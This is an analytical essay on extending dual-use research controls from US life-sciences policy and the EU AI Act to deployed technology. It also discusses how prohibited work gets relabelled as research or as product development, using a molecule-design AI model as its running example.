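# Extending Dual-Use Research Controls to Deployed Technology and Preventing the Relabelling of Prohibited Work

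## Dual-use research, deployed technology and the gap between their rules

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. Governments mostly control it at the start, when a funder or committee reviews the proposal and approves it, attaches conditions or refuses it. Different laws govern finished products, and these usually apply when somebody sells or uses them. Legislators and agencies generally wrote the two sets of rules separately, so work that one set forbids or restricts can sometimes continue if it is relabelled as something the other set covers.

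Lawmakers could regulate products and leave research free, extend research controls to the deployed system, or ban a dangerous outcome regardless of what the work leading to it is called. Much of the experience with these remedies comes from biology, chemistry and weapons treaties. The newest field for them is artificial intelligence (AI), where the same model can quickly go from experiment to paid service.

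### What "dual use" and "deployment" mean

*Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) traces two current meanings of "dual use". In European and American export law, a dual-use item has both civil and military applications, and the classification depends on the nature of the item. Biologists came to use the phrase differently. A 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences described technologies that people can use for human betterment and misuse for bioterrorism, which shifts attention to the user and the setting. Analysts at the University of Maryland later widened the idea further to include accidents.

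Most research rules are based on the biological sense of "dual use", and a case from 2001 shows why that sense was needed. Harris recounts in *Dual-Use Threats* that Australian scientists looking for a contraceptive to control mice unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus. Their published paper also showed how someone might construct a new and highly virulent pathogen. Because the work was meant for pest control, weapons inspectors would have had no reason to visit.

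Taken literally, though, "usable for good or ill" covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of a kitchen knife and suggest reserving "dual use" for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. US officials set a similar limit with the category "dual-use research of concern", or DURC. Under the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), life-sciences research qualifies if experts can reasonably anticipate that it will yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The policy defines "reasonably anticipated" to mean that experts in the field would expect the result with a non-trivial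 likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis think the idea of DURC is not tied to biology, and they propose applying it to large language models, the AI systems that generate text. The wording would transfer easily, but forecasting the results would be harder. A virologist proposes a particular experiment with a fairly narrow range of results, whereas a general-purpose model has uses that its developers have not thought of, a difficulty the two acknowledge.

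Deployment means making a system available for real use by customers, the public or the developer's own staff. Use only within the developing company is called internal deployment, which is easy to overlook because nothing goes on sale.

### Relabelling runs both ways

Relabelling means describing work that a rule forbids or burdens as something the rule does not cover, and continuing it without changing its substance. A laboratory that redesigns an experiment to remove the danger has complied with the rule, even if the new project also has a new title.

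People sometimes present forbidden research as product development. The largest known example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which Moscow expanded after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that outlaws such weapons. The programme grew to employ some 65,000 people. Harris describes much of it as hidden in plain sight, in facilities that did research and development for pharmaceutical and other civilian industries. The real task of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm, was to work on human pathogens. The case shows that relabelling can happen on a huge scale. But it involved a state deceiving other states under a treaty with no meaningful means of checking compliance, so it is weak evidence of how often a university or a company would try it.

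Relabelling also happens in the other direction, when a company presents a product as research. Companies have an incentive to do this wherever a product law exempts research, as the EU's AI Act does. For example, a firm could open a system to thousands of paying users and call it a research trial, although the users would get the same system, with the same hazards, as in a commercial launch. Which way people relabel depends on which regime is lighter, and that can differ between countries and fields.

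The name given to research is a poor guide to what the work involves, even when nobody is hiding anything. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, faced this problem while preparing *High Risk Research* (2026), a report on "gain-of-function research of concern". The term refers roughly to work that changes a microorganism's traits in ways that could make it more harmful to people. Scientists and officials still dispute the term, so the auditors had to write their own definition and then decide which studies met it, including some that did not use the phrase.

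### Rules that work by list, by outcome and by purpose

Anyone who drafts a rule has to choose how to identify what it covers, and each method leaves a different way round.

A list-based rule names agents, items or techniques. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied to 15 agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The main strength of such a list is that researchers can check it quickly, but they can also avoid the rule by working with something that is not on it. During consultation on a companion policy, one commenter suggested dropping the list and reviewing any research that produced one of seven worrying effects. According to the *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, officials there kept the 15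 agents because many institutions would be doing such reviews for the first time. They also left out weakened strains.

Lists also fall behind events, sometimes for good reasons. When the virus that causes COVID-19 appeared, US health officials had to decide whether to add it to the register of "select agents", the dangerous pathogens whose possession federal law controls. Listing it would have imposed reporting and inspection duties on the clinics that were diagnosing and treating patients, and officials could legally waive those duties for at most 60 days. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes a trade-off between slowing the emergency response and allowing risky research on a known pandemic pathogen without adequate oversight.

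An outcome-based rule applies to anything that produces, or is likely to produce, a stated result, whatever its name. The U.S. Government's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) covered any pathogen that was likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people and that scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent, so researchers could not avoid it simply by swapping one virus for another. But reviewers apply the rule before the experiment, so coverage depends on a prediction, and a researcher who predicts a mild result is not covered. The US health department's version of the rule depended on what a funding agency "reasonably anticipated", and GAO found that the department had supplied no standard for interpreting those words. Agencies acting in good faith could therefore read the same proposal differently, and a less honest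 applicant could exploit the ambiguity.

Under a purpose-based rule, whether something is allowed depends on why someone holds or makes it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", which treaty lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The criterion needs no updating, and the treaty's members have confirmed at every review conference that it covers new science. A state can evade it by falsely claiming a permitted purpose, as the Soviet Union did.

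Researchers can also easily restate the purpose of their work in good faith. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recall the 2005 paper in which scientists reported reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The scientists had spoken of "historical curiosity", and in a late revision they added that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health. Nothing suggests that they were insincere, but the addition did not change the experiment, so a regulator who relied on the stated purpose would have been assessing the wording rather than the research.

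Drafters often combine the methods. The U.S. Government's 2012 policy used all three. It covered research only if it involved both a listed agent and one of seven effects, and one of those effects, the disruption of immunity, counted only if it lacked a "clinical or agricultural justification". The Australia Group, through which countries coordinate export controls, adds a "catch-all" to its lists, under which members also control unlisted items when they have information that a buyer may want them for biological weapons.

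Combining methods can create loopholes as well as close them. Under the U.S. Government's 2017 guidance, a pathogen modified in the course of vaccine development or surveillance did not count as "enhanced", even if it had become more transmissible or more virulent. This exception protected useful and mostly routine work, but it also gave researchers a reason to label their work "vaccine development".

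### The US policy line from 2012 to 2026

American policy on this research has moved back and forth among these methods:

- March 2012: federal agencies start reviewing the research they fund or conduct on the 15 listed agents and toxins.
- September 2014: a companion policy gives the universities and other institutions that receive the money their own review duties, effective a year later. In October the government separately pauses funding for selected experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
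- January 2017: the White House issues the outcome-based guidance. The health department adopts a matching framework in December, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its research arm, ends the pause with NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). No other department built a review process under the guidance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).
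- May 2024: a single policy merges the three earlier ones. It takes effect in May 2025, the same month in which a presidential order calls for new rules.
- July 2026: the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the whole line. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, sums up the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

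### Who checks what, and when

Research reviewers do most of their work before the research begins. According to GAO, the health department's agencies assess the pathogen, the proposed experiment and the planned safeguards before they award a grant or let their own scientists start, and they can refuse if the safeguards fall short. Universities also run their own committees. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), on a draft biosafety policy, describes biosafety committees, boards that protect human subjects, and animal care committees as the three pillars of institutional oversight in biomedicine.

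Product regulators get involved at the end of development. They typically check whether a product works as its maker claims and is safe for the buyer. Medicines are a partial exception, because drug regulators start supervising at the first human trial. Dividing oversight this way is sensible for ordinary work, since research reviewers can stop a hazard before it exists and product regulators have an actual product to test.

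Controls on dual-use research can lapse when a project passes from researchers to a company. In the United States, research duties depend on federal funding. The Office of Science and Technology Policy confirmed in 2014 that institutions with no federal life-sciences funding did not have to comply, and in 2024 the U.S. Government could only "strongly encourage" them to set up similar procedures. A team that leaves a university for a privately financed company can therefore continue its project without those duties. Safeguards that funders write into the terms of an award also tend to be lost when a company later licenses the result, because the company never signed those terms.

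Product law may apply late, or not at all if the technology is only deployed internally, since that involves no sale. A regulator who does examine the product may have no access to the research reviewers' concerns. GAO found that the health department reports on its reviews of higher-risk projects to other federal bodies but not more widely.

Some rules still apply when research becomes deployed technology. The select agent regulations apply to whoever possesses a listed pathogen, export controls apply to companies as much as to universities, and US criminal law forbids anyone to develop biological weapons. These rules mostly concern materials, exports and weapons, so they do much less to control a computer model that no one has yet used to make anything.

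### A running example: the molecule-design model

A university laboratory might train an AI model to design biological molecules. A spin-out company could then take over the model and sell access to it. A customer could request a design from the model and make the molecule.

| Step | Who is responsible | Rules most likely to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The lead researcher, the university and the funder | Research review, largely voluntary for purely computational work |
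| Selling access | The company | Product, consumer and contract law, and any AI statute |
| Making the molecule | The customer, with its institution and funder if it has them | Laboratory biosafety rules, select agent regulations, and product law if the customer sells the result |

The training step is *in silico*, meaning it takes place wholly on computers. US officials asked in 2013 whether their policy should cover such work and then left it out. In 2024 they encouraged institutions to voluntarily review models that could directly enable the design of dangerous agents. The July 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new group will monitor the field instead.

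At the next step, the company has no research grant and so no research reviewer. If a federally funded customer proposes to make a dangerous agent that the model designed, the research rules apply again. A privately funded customer is encouraged to follow them. Most customers will want an enzyme or a candidate drug, and the rules will never apply to them.

Policy analysts tend to divide the subject in similar ways. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has one section on general-purpose AI models, one on biological AI tools, and one on laboratory regulation and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The molecule in the example could move through the areas covered by the last two sections in an afternoon.

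The work can be relabelled in either direction. If the university's committee objects to a training run, the laboratory can move it to the company and call it product development. If the company faces restrictions under a product law, it can describe its paying customers as research partners. Even if nobody misdescribes anything, the model may still go from the laboratory to the customer without any outsider having a duty to examine it. A rule aimed only at false labels would not cover that case.

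## The case for regulating products and leaving research free

Some people would deliberately keep the gap between research rules and product rules. Scientists could then study and build whatever the general law allows, and special duties would begin only when somebody sells the result or puts it to real use. Supporters accept that research can lead to dangerous things, but they would rather check at release, when there is a finished system to examine and a company or institution responsible for it. The EU largely took this approach in its AI Act of 2024, and most of the detailed argument about the approach concerns the wording of that law.

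### Why wait for the product

Most technologies do harm when people use them. A program that ranks job applicants unfairly hurts nobody while it is on a university server, but it can hurt thousands of people once employers buy it. The harm also depends on the user and the setting, which a regulator can see at release but only guess at beforehand. This is a good argument about most software, but a poor one about a virus that can escape from the laboratory that made it or a paper that shows readers how to make such a virus.

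Researchers also cannot reliably predict where their work will lead. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) points out that even honest developers may be unable to judge the practical potential of an early project. A committee that judged projects by their expected results would probably have approved the Australian mousepox experiment, and it could easily block work that would never have become dangerous.

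Before the AI Act, several people took this uncertainty as a reason to hold off on regulation, and Gill-Pedro and Moberg (2024), in *YSEC Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions 2023*, quote some of them. The legal scholar Chris Reed preferred "masterly inactivity" to "a rush to regulate in ignorance". Straub, writing in 2017, wanted AI scientists to be "free from concern that some AIs might be banned". Brian Krzanich, who then ran the chip maker Intel, thought it too early to regulate a technology in its infancy. All three resisted early rules on AI in general, so they went further than the product-first position, which depends on firm rules at the point of sale.

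Another argument rests on the freedom of science. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research shall be "free of constraint". The EU's legislators appealed to the same idea in Recital 25 of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, where they wrote that the law "should respect freedom of science, and should not undermine research and development activity". Part of the argument is that knowledge is worth having for its own sake and that officials are poor judges of which questions deserve an answer.

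The other part of the case is that protecting people from a dangerous system requires somebody to study one. In 2021 Michal Kosinski published a paper reporting that facial-recognition software can infer people's political orientation from ordinary photographs. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, list it among research that touches on practices the Act prohibits. Companies may no longer sell a system that sorts individuals by their political opinions in this way. A rule against building such a system at all would also have prevented Kosinski's paper, which warned people that it was possible.

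Freedom of science has never meant exemption from all rules, though. Medical researchers accept ethics committees, and under Recital 25 all research must follow recognised ethical standards and the rest of EU law. The argument requires anyone who wants to restrict research to justify doing so, and some constitutions make this a legal requirement. But it doesn't show that no restriction could be justified.

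Finally, a finished product is easier to inspect than a research proposal, which contains mostly expectations. Under the AI Act, the regulator takes a system's "intended purpose" from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and an inspector can test the system's performance against it. But the provider writes those documents, so somebody still has to compare them with what the system actually does.

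Universities have pressed this position hardest, for practical reasons. TU/e's *Finding the balance between ethics and innovation in AI* describes how staff at the technical university in Eindhoven read an early draft of the Act. The draft's research exemption lapsed if the research ended up in a product, and one of them said this was "exactly the kind of research we do". A colleague, Hommerson, went to the European Parliament in February 2023 to ask for a total exemption. Hommerson accepted that the university was responsible for what it made, but thought obeying the same regulations as a company would be "far too onerous on us".

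### How the AI Act draws the line

The Act's main duties fall on a "provider" who places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current definitions. Placing on the market means supplying a system in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose.

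Two exemptions protect research. One, Article 2(6), exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, from the Act if developers build them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption has no end date, so a laboratory can keep using such a system for years.

Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development before release, including openly commercial work, but the exemption ends when the system reaches the market or enters service. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", meaning a temporary trial of the system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a hospital that tries out a diagnostic system for six months. The hospital needs the patients' consent and the authorities' approval, but if the trial meets the Act's conditions, it does not count as a release.

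Recital 25 explains how the two exemptions work together. (Recitals are the non-binding introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles.) Product-oriented research is outside the Act, but the resulting product must comply like any other once it is released. An ordinary AI tool does not become exempt just because a researcher uses it.

Whether Article 2(6) applies depends on the system's purpose both when the developers build it and when somebody puts it to use. Meszaros and colleagues work through the four combinations, and most of the examples here are theirs.

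| Purpose when built | Purpose when used | Exempt under Article 2(6)? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | Research only | Yes | A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and never uses it for diagnosis |
| Research only | Something else | No | A clinic adopts the same system to diagnose patients |
| Something else | Research only | Unclear | Developers start on a melanoma detector for patients, change their minds and finish it as a research tool |
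| Something else | Something else | No | A hospital builds a system to diagnose lung cancer and uses it in routine care |

The melanoma case is difficult because Article 2(6) requires a research purpose at both moments. Under a literal reading, the developers lose the exemption because of a plan they have dropped, even though their system is no more dangerous than the university's. Meszaros and colleagues consider this result illogical. They are more certain that a commercial lung-cancer system is not exempt when a university buys it and uses it only for research, because its maker built it for the market. This probably adds little burden in practice, since the seller had to comply anyway.

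The Act's definition of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Apollo Research thinks Article 2(6) offers only a narrow exemption once a company uses a model internally for real work.

Article 5 contains the outright bans, on practices such as social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work. Most of them forbid marketing a system, putting it into service or using it, but not developing it. A company could therefore build and refine a system in its laboratory for reading office workers' emotions, as long as it neither released the system nor tested it in a real office.

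Wernick and Meding argue that even in-house research on a prohibited system could create liability, because Article 5 bans use as well as sale, and that no research exemption applies. The wording of Article 2 counts against them. Paragraphs 6 and 8 both state that "this Regulation", which includes Article 5, does not apply to the research they cover. Paragraph 12 exempts open-source systems but expressly keeps the bans in force, so the legislators could have done the same for research. The warning is sounder for researchers who buy an emotion-recognition system and try it on office staff, since neither research exemption covers a product already on the market.

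The molecule-design model shows what happens when research leads to a product that the law barely regulates. The university can train the model under either exemption, but neither covers the spin-out company once it starts selling access. Even then, the Act's detailed duties apply mainly to general-purpose models and to "high-risk" systems, used in areas such as hiring, education and policing or as safety parts of regulated products. Designing biological molecules is not on the high-risk list, and Article 5 does not ban it. Unless the model counts as general-purpose, the company would have very few duties under the Act. To change that, legislators would have to add a product category, because a narrower research exemption would not add to the company's duties.

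### The text after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to Article 2(6) or 2(8). The amendments apply the product-first approach to a new problem by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), these bans apply from 2 December 2026.

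A provider breaks the new rules by releasing a system meant to produce such material. It also breaks them if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes. Calling the system an art tool would not exempt the provider. Yet the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) say the prohibition should not stop providers "from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images, video and audio. They are also meant to leave room for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, where national law provides a defence for handling child abuse material.

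In the recital defending these bans, the legislators describe them as justified limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. The recital does not mention freedom of science, presumably because a ban that starts at release hardly affects research.

The amendments also allow supervised real-world testing of more kinds of AI, including high-risk systems in products such as medical devices. This gives developers a lawful alternative to disguising a trial as laboratory work. But according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), companies also get more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Delaying some duties is harder to reconcile with the product-first case, because leaving research free makes sense if firm duties apply once the research becomes a product.

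### Research as a shield

Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, raised the best-known objection while the Act was still a draft. Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) summarises Colonna's argument that the drafters treated research as simpler than it is. Modern projects often involve many organisations, public and private, and overlooking this invites regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging one's affairs to fall under the lighter rule. In Gill-Pedro and Moberg's account, Colonna describes companies with private aims collaborating with public institutions to gain an exemption that lawmakers had intended for the public good.

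Under the adopted wording, a company would struggle to do this openly, because a project with a commercial aim does not have research as its "sole purpose", whoever the partners are. But proving a commercial aim is difficult. Meszaros and colleagues observe that intentions change over time and that outsiders find it hard to establish the original ones. EU law also has no single definition of scientific research to measure them against.

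The exemption for work before release creates different opportunities. Meszaros and colleagues imagine four ways to get the benefit of a real-world test while claiming to be in the laboratory:

- A Belgian company hires a firm in India to test its medical system on patients there.
- Developers say they are running a simulation, but keep feeding it live data.
- A company splits a diagnostic platform into parts and gets approval to test one of them in a hospital, while the undeclared parts benefit from the data back in the laboratory.
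- A silent device in a hospital room records consultations and sends them to the developer, whose system makes its predictions out of the doctors' sight.

These cases are hypothetical, so they show where the wording is weak but not how often anyone exploits it. If the developer of the silent device intends it for diagnosis, running it on live consultations may well count as testing it for that purpose, even though no doctor sees the output. If the device only checks the hardware or the data connection, it probably stays within the exemption. The Act does not define "real-world conditions", so a regulator would have to infer the boundary from the rules on testing.

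Meszaros and colleagues expect such schemes to fail, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU, wherever the provider is based. This reasoning works for the hospital device but works badly for the trial in India, where the system affects nobody in Europe. In that case, the EU has to rely on the Belgian company's duty to comply in full if it later wants to sell the system in Europe.

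This is the best general reply to Colonna. A false research label only delays regulation, because a product that needs customers must eventually reach the market. A firm with paying users is already supplying its system commercially, and calling that a research trial would not exempt it. The reply is weaker where a developer can do harm without releasing anything, or where the harm happens during the trial. Meszaros and colleagues would add criteria for deciding when a system has left the research stage, and would require more disclosure from research projects with private partners.

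### The burden on genuine researchers

Other critics think the exemptions protect researchers too little. The words "sole purpose" also create difficulties for honest academics in mixed projects, not only for companies that present product development as research. Public funders sometimes require an industrial partner. Following the legal scholar Michèle Finck, who published *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* in 2025, Wernick and Meding call Article 2(6) precarious. They say researchers can hardly foresee when a partnership will cross from science into product development.

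Wernick and Meding worry mainly that publishing a system could end its research exemption. Major AI conferences encourage researchers to post their code and models on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Supplying a system can count as placing it on the market even when it is free, and Article 2(6) mentions only putting a system into service. Meszaros and colleagues assume that a system released solely for research stays exempt, but the literal wording supports Wernick and Meding's reading.

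The consequences could be serious for a small research group. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, govern the training data and keep detailed documentation. Breaking those rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million, and breaking the bans in Article 5 can bring one of up to €35 million. The open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk or prohibited systems.

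Wernick and Meding consider the argument that, because the Charter protects science, judges should read any silence about publication in favour of researchers. They answer that legislators have already given effect to that freedom through the exemptions, which do not extend to publication. This answer seems hasty, since courts commonly use fundamental rights to interpret unclear provisions. Wernick and Meding also consider the argument that the Act is product law and science does not make products. They reply, more convincingly, that the Act also protects people's fundamental rights, which a research system can affect.

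The most promising reply is that a scientist who uploads a model is not engaged in a "commercial activity". Under the European Commission's guide to EU product law, that depends on how regularly someone supplies goods, what the goods are and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists are excluded, and a doctoral student who posts one model with a paper closely resembles an occasional supplier. Wernick and Meding object that the Act seems to cover anything done in a professional context. On that reading, the Act is more likely to cover a corporate laboratory that releases models every month than the student, which may be the right outcome.

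In the meantime, Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish a model's bare weights instead of a working system, state that it is for research only, and make anyone who downloads it agree to that condition. This is sensible legal advice, but a company that wanted to pass off a product as research could follow it fully too. Wernick and Meding recognise this danger and would like the EU to confirm a freedom to publish, perhaps with a label for "pre-compliant research publications", with safeguards to keep commercial developers from using the same route.

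In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) argue more broadly that the exemptions rest on an outdated distinction between commercial and non-commercial research. They expect a repeat of what happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its special provisions for research were meant to give scientists flexibility, but in their view the attached safeguards often became bureaucratic hurdles, especially for small institutions. They fear "compliance-driven research", in which scientists choose safe topics over important ones.

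Part of this argument is misplaced. Article 2(8) protects a company's laboratory as fully as a university's, and commercial activity matters only when somebody supplies the system to others. Bizzaro and Napolitano also argue from the text of the law and offer no data on delayed or abandoned projects. Their point about uncertainty is stronger, because researchers have told the Commission the same thing. The European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* records requests for guidance on how both exemptions apply in practice, particularly in pre-clinical research and product development.

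Kostov (2026), in *„Privilegien“ bei der Erforschung maschinellen Lernens*, argues that even if the Act excluded research completely, machine learning scientists may feel pressure to comply, because their field emphasises moving results into practice and has a problem with irreproducible results. Kostov considers the effects of this pressure mixed. Hovy (2023), in *What does the EU AI Act mean for Research?*, is more optimistic, arguing that the paperwork may make Europe less attractive to researchers but that better documentation will probably make their work more thorough.

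### The Council of Europe's clause

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, took a different approach in its 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. A July 2023 working draft, which Gill-Pedro and Moberg quote, referred to rules for the "design, development, use and decommissioning" of AI. Article 3 of the final treaty excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Members must still, where appropriate, share information about significant risks that arise in research.

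This clause has no "sole purpose" test, so nobody needs to ask what the developers of the melanoma detector first intended. It also gives a clearer answer about the silent device in the hospital room, because recording patients could plainly interfere with their privacy whether or not the developer is testing the system for its intended purpose. But somebody again has to predict, before a test, what it might do to people's rights. The treaty binds states, not laboratories, so each government has to decide who makes that judgement.

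## The case for carrying research controls through to the deployed system

Rules that apply only from release come too late for a system that can do harm before then. Some reformers would therefore start review at the research stage and continue it through deployment. They argue that if the hazard lies in a capability, review should follow that capability into the model, the product and its use, regardless of who funds the work or what it is called at each stage. Anyone who took over the work would inherit the conditions reviewers set at the start, and the work would be reviewed again when it changed form.

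The select agent rules already apply to anyone who holds a listed pathogen, but the United States has no equivalent for a capability stored in software. In the molecule-design example, a university committee might approve the training run on condition that the model refuses to design toxins. Under a carry-through rule, the spin-out company would inherit that condition along with the model.

Some hazards also appear only after release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents able to carry out long tasks on their own may increasingly coordinate several biological tools, from scientific reasoning to laboratory automation. A committee could approve each tool separately and never consider the combination, which exists only once somebody connects them.

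Users also bring their own intentions to a deployed system. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic of five cases in which people hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Five is a small number and includes only the people Anthropic caught, but no committee reviewing the model's training could have known about them.

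### The US policy of July 2026, step by step

The most developed research control now in force is the U.S. Government's policy of 20 July 2026. It works through money, by barring federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research, or DGOF. To count as DGOF, research must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules;
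2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an agent that has been eradicated or gone extinct.

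The work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences" for health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Officials count information hazards among these, so an experiment could qualify because of what people would learn from its publication.

The seven outcomes closely follow those in the 2012 policy, but they now apply to any microorganism or infectious material that can cause disease or damage, with no list of agents. Officials also dropped the old exception for work that disrupts immunity but has a clinical or agricultural justification.

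Agencies can't fund DGOF. They can fund "potential DGOF", meaning work that could lead to one of the outcomes, but only after an independent board has reviewed it. The board checks that the project, with any changes the researchers have agreed to, will not turn into DGOF. It does not weigh whether a dangerous experiment is worth the risk.

The difference between the two categories is probability. For potential outcomes, the policy keeps the 2024 test of a "non-trivial likelihood", but it does not define "substantial risk". Two honest virologists could therefore put the same experiment in different categories, and its category would determine whether it was banned.

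Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and confirm the answer in writing. A researcher who decides it is neither makes a "negative attestation". An official at the university or company then certifies that the application is accurate. The first judgement is therefore made by the person who most wants the project to go ahead, though that person usually also understands it best.

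If the researcher thinks the project may qualify, a committee at the institution helps prepare a short analysis of risks and benefits before the researcher applies. The committee needs at least five members with relevant life-sciences expertise and no conflicts of interest. If the agency is interested in the proposal, the researcher and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

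That plan can reach beyond the laboratory. Officials list cybersecurity, limits on physical access and restrictions on "transfers of technology and intellectual property" among the possible safeguards. An agency could use the transfer restrictions to stop a university from licensing a result to a company that would not accept the same safeguards. This is the policy's best tool for extending controls to deployed technology, but agencies don't have to use it, and the plan binds the institution that took the grant rather than the company that buys the licence.

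A single independent board serves all the funding agencies. It should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for public health emergencies and work critical to national security. The funding agency then makes the final decision. The agencies set up the board themselves, so its independence will depend heavily on who sits on it and how strictly it applies its conflict-of-interest rules.

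Oversight continues after the grant. The institution's committee checks the project at least once a year, and the researcher must stop if the risk increases. If the work may have become DGOF, the researcher must halt it immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. Unlike a one-off approval, these rules can bring a project under control because of what happens in the laboratory, even if the proposal looked harmless.

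The board may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. These audits matter for relabelling because anyone who wanted to hide a dangerous project would answer no. But 25% is a ceiling, so a board that audited nothing would still comply, and even at the maximum, random audits would miss three false answers in four. Agencies must also check the attestations on every proposal they are considering for funding, though they will mostly check them against the researcher's own description of the work.

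An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. A researcher's violation may count as the employer's. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets the government recover three times its losses and lets insiders sue on its behalf. A colleague who knew that an attestation was false would have a financial reason to report it, which may deter people more than a random audit would.

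### Where the policy stops

The policy's largest gap is privately funded research, which it covers only in part. An institution that takes any federal life-sciences money must check all of its life-sciences research against the definitions, including projects that a company or charity pays for, and must report privately funded DGOF to its main funding agency every year. But the government only "strongly encouraged" institutions to stop such research. A university could therefore do an experiment with private money that it could not do with a federal grant, as long as it reported the work and no other law forbade it.

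A company that takes no federal money does not have to report, though ignoring the policy may count against it if it later applies for funding. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require legislation, and it has asked a working group to look at privately funded research.

The policy's most important gap for AI is computational work, which it leaves almost entirely alone until somebody proposes to make the agent. One reason is that the definition of DGOF covers research "with a biological agent", and a trained model contains no agent. Nextgov reports that the month before the policy appeared, technology executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA orders. This requirement would put a check between the design and the physical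 molecule, regardless of who trained or funded the model.

The policy also does not prohibit the development of "essential medical products", which it never defines. This is probably not a full exemption, because a footnote tells reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harms. But applicants have a reason to describe their work as medical, much as they did under the 2017 vaccine exception. The U.S. Government promises "risk-informed approaches through the research and development lifecycle" in its summary, but none of the policy's duties apply to a finished product or its users.

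The related rules on biosafety also cover only research. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing its guidelines on genetically engineered material with a broader biosafety policy that would also cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), the new policy would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports, and only to research "in laboratory settings".

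Much of the July policy is also not yet in operation. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the board and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, kept projects already flagged as potential DGOF on hold until the agency set its own requirements, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused in September. NIH does not appear to have published those requirements by early December. The requirements will need to clarify a good deal, since even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

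### Extending review to models and private companies

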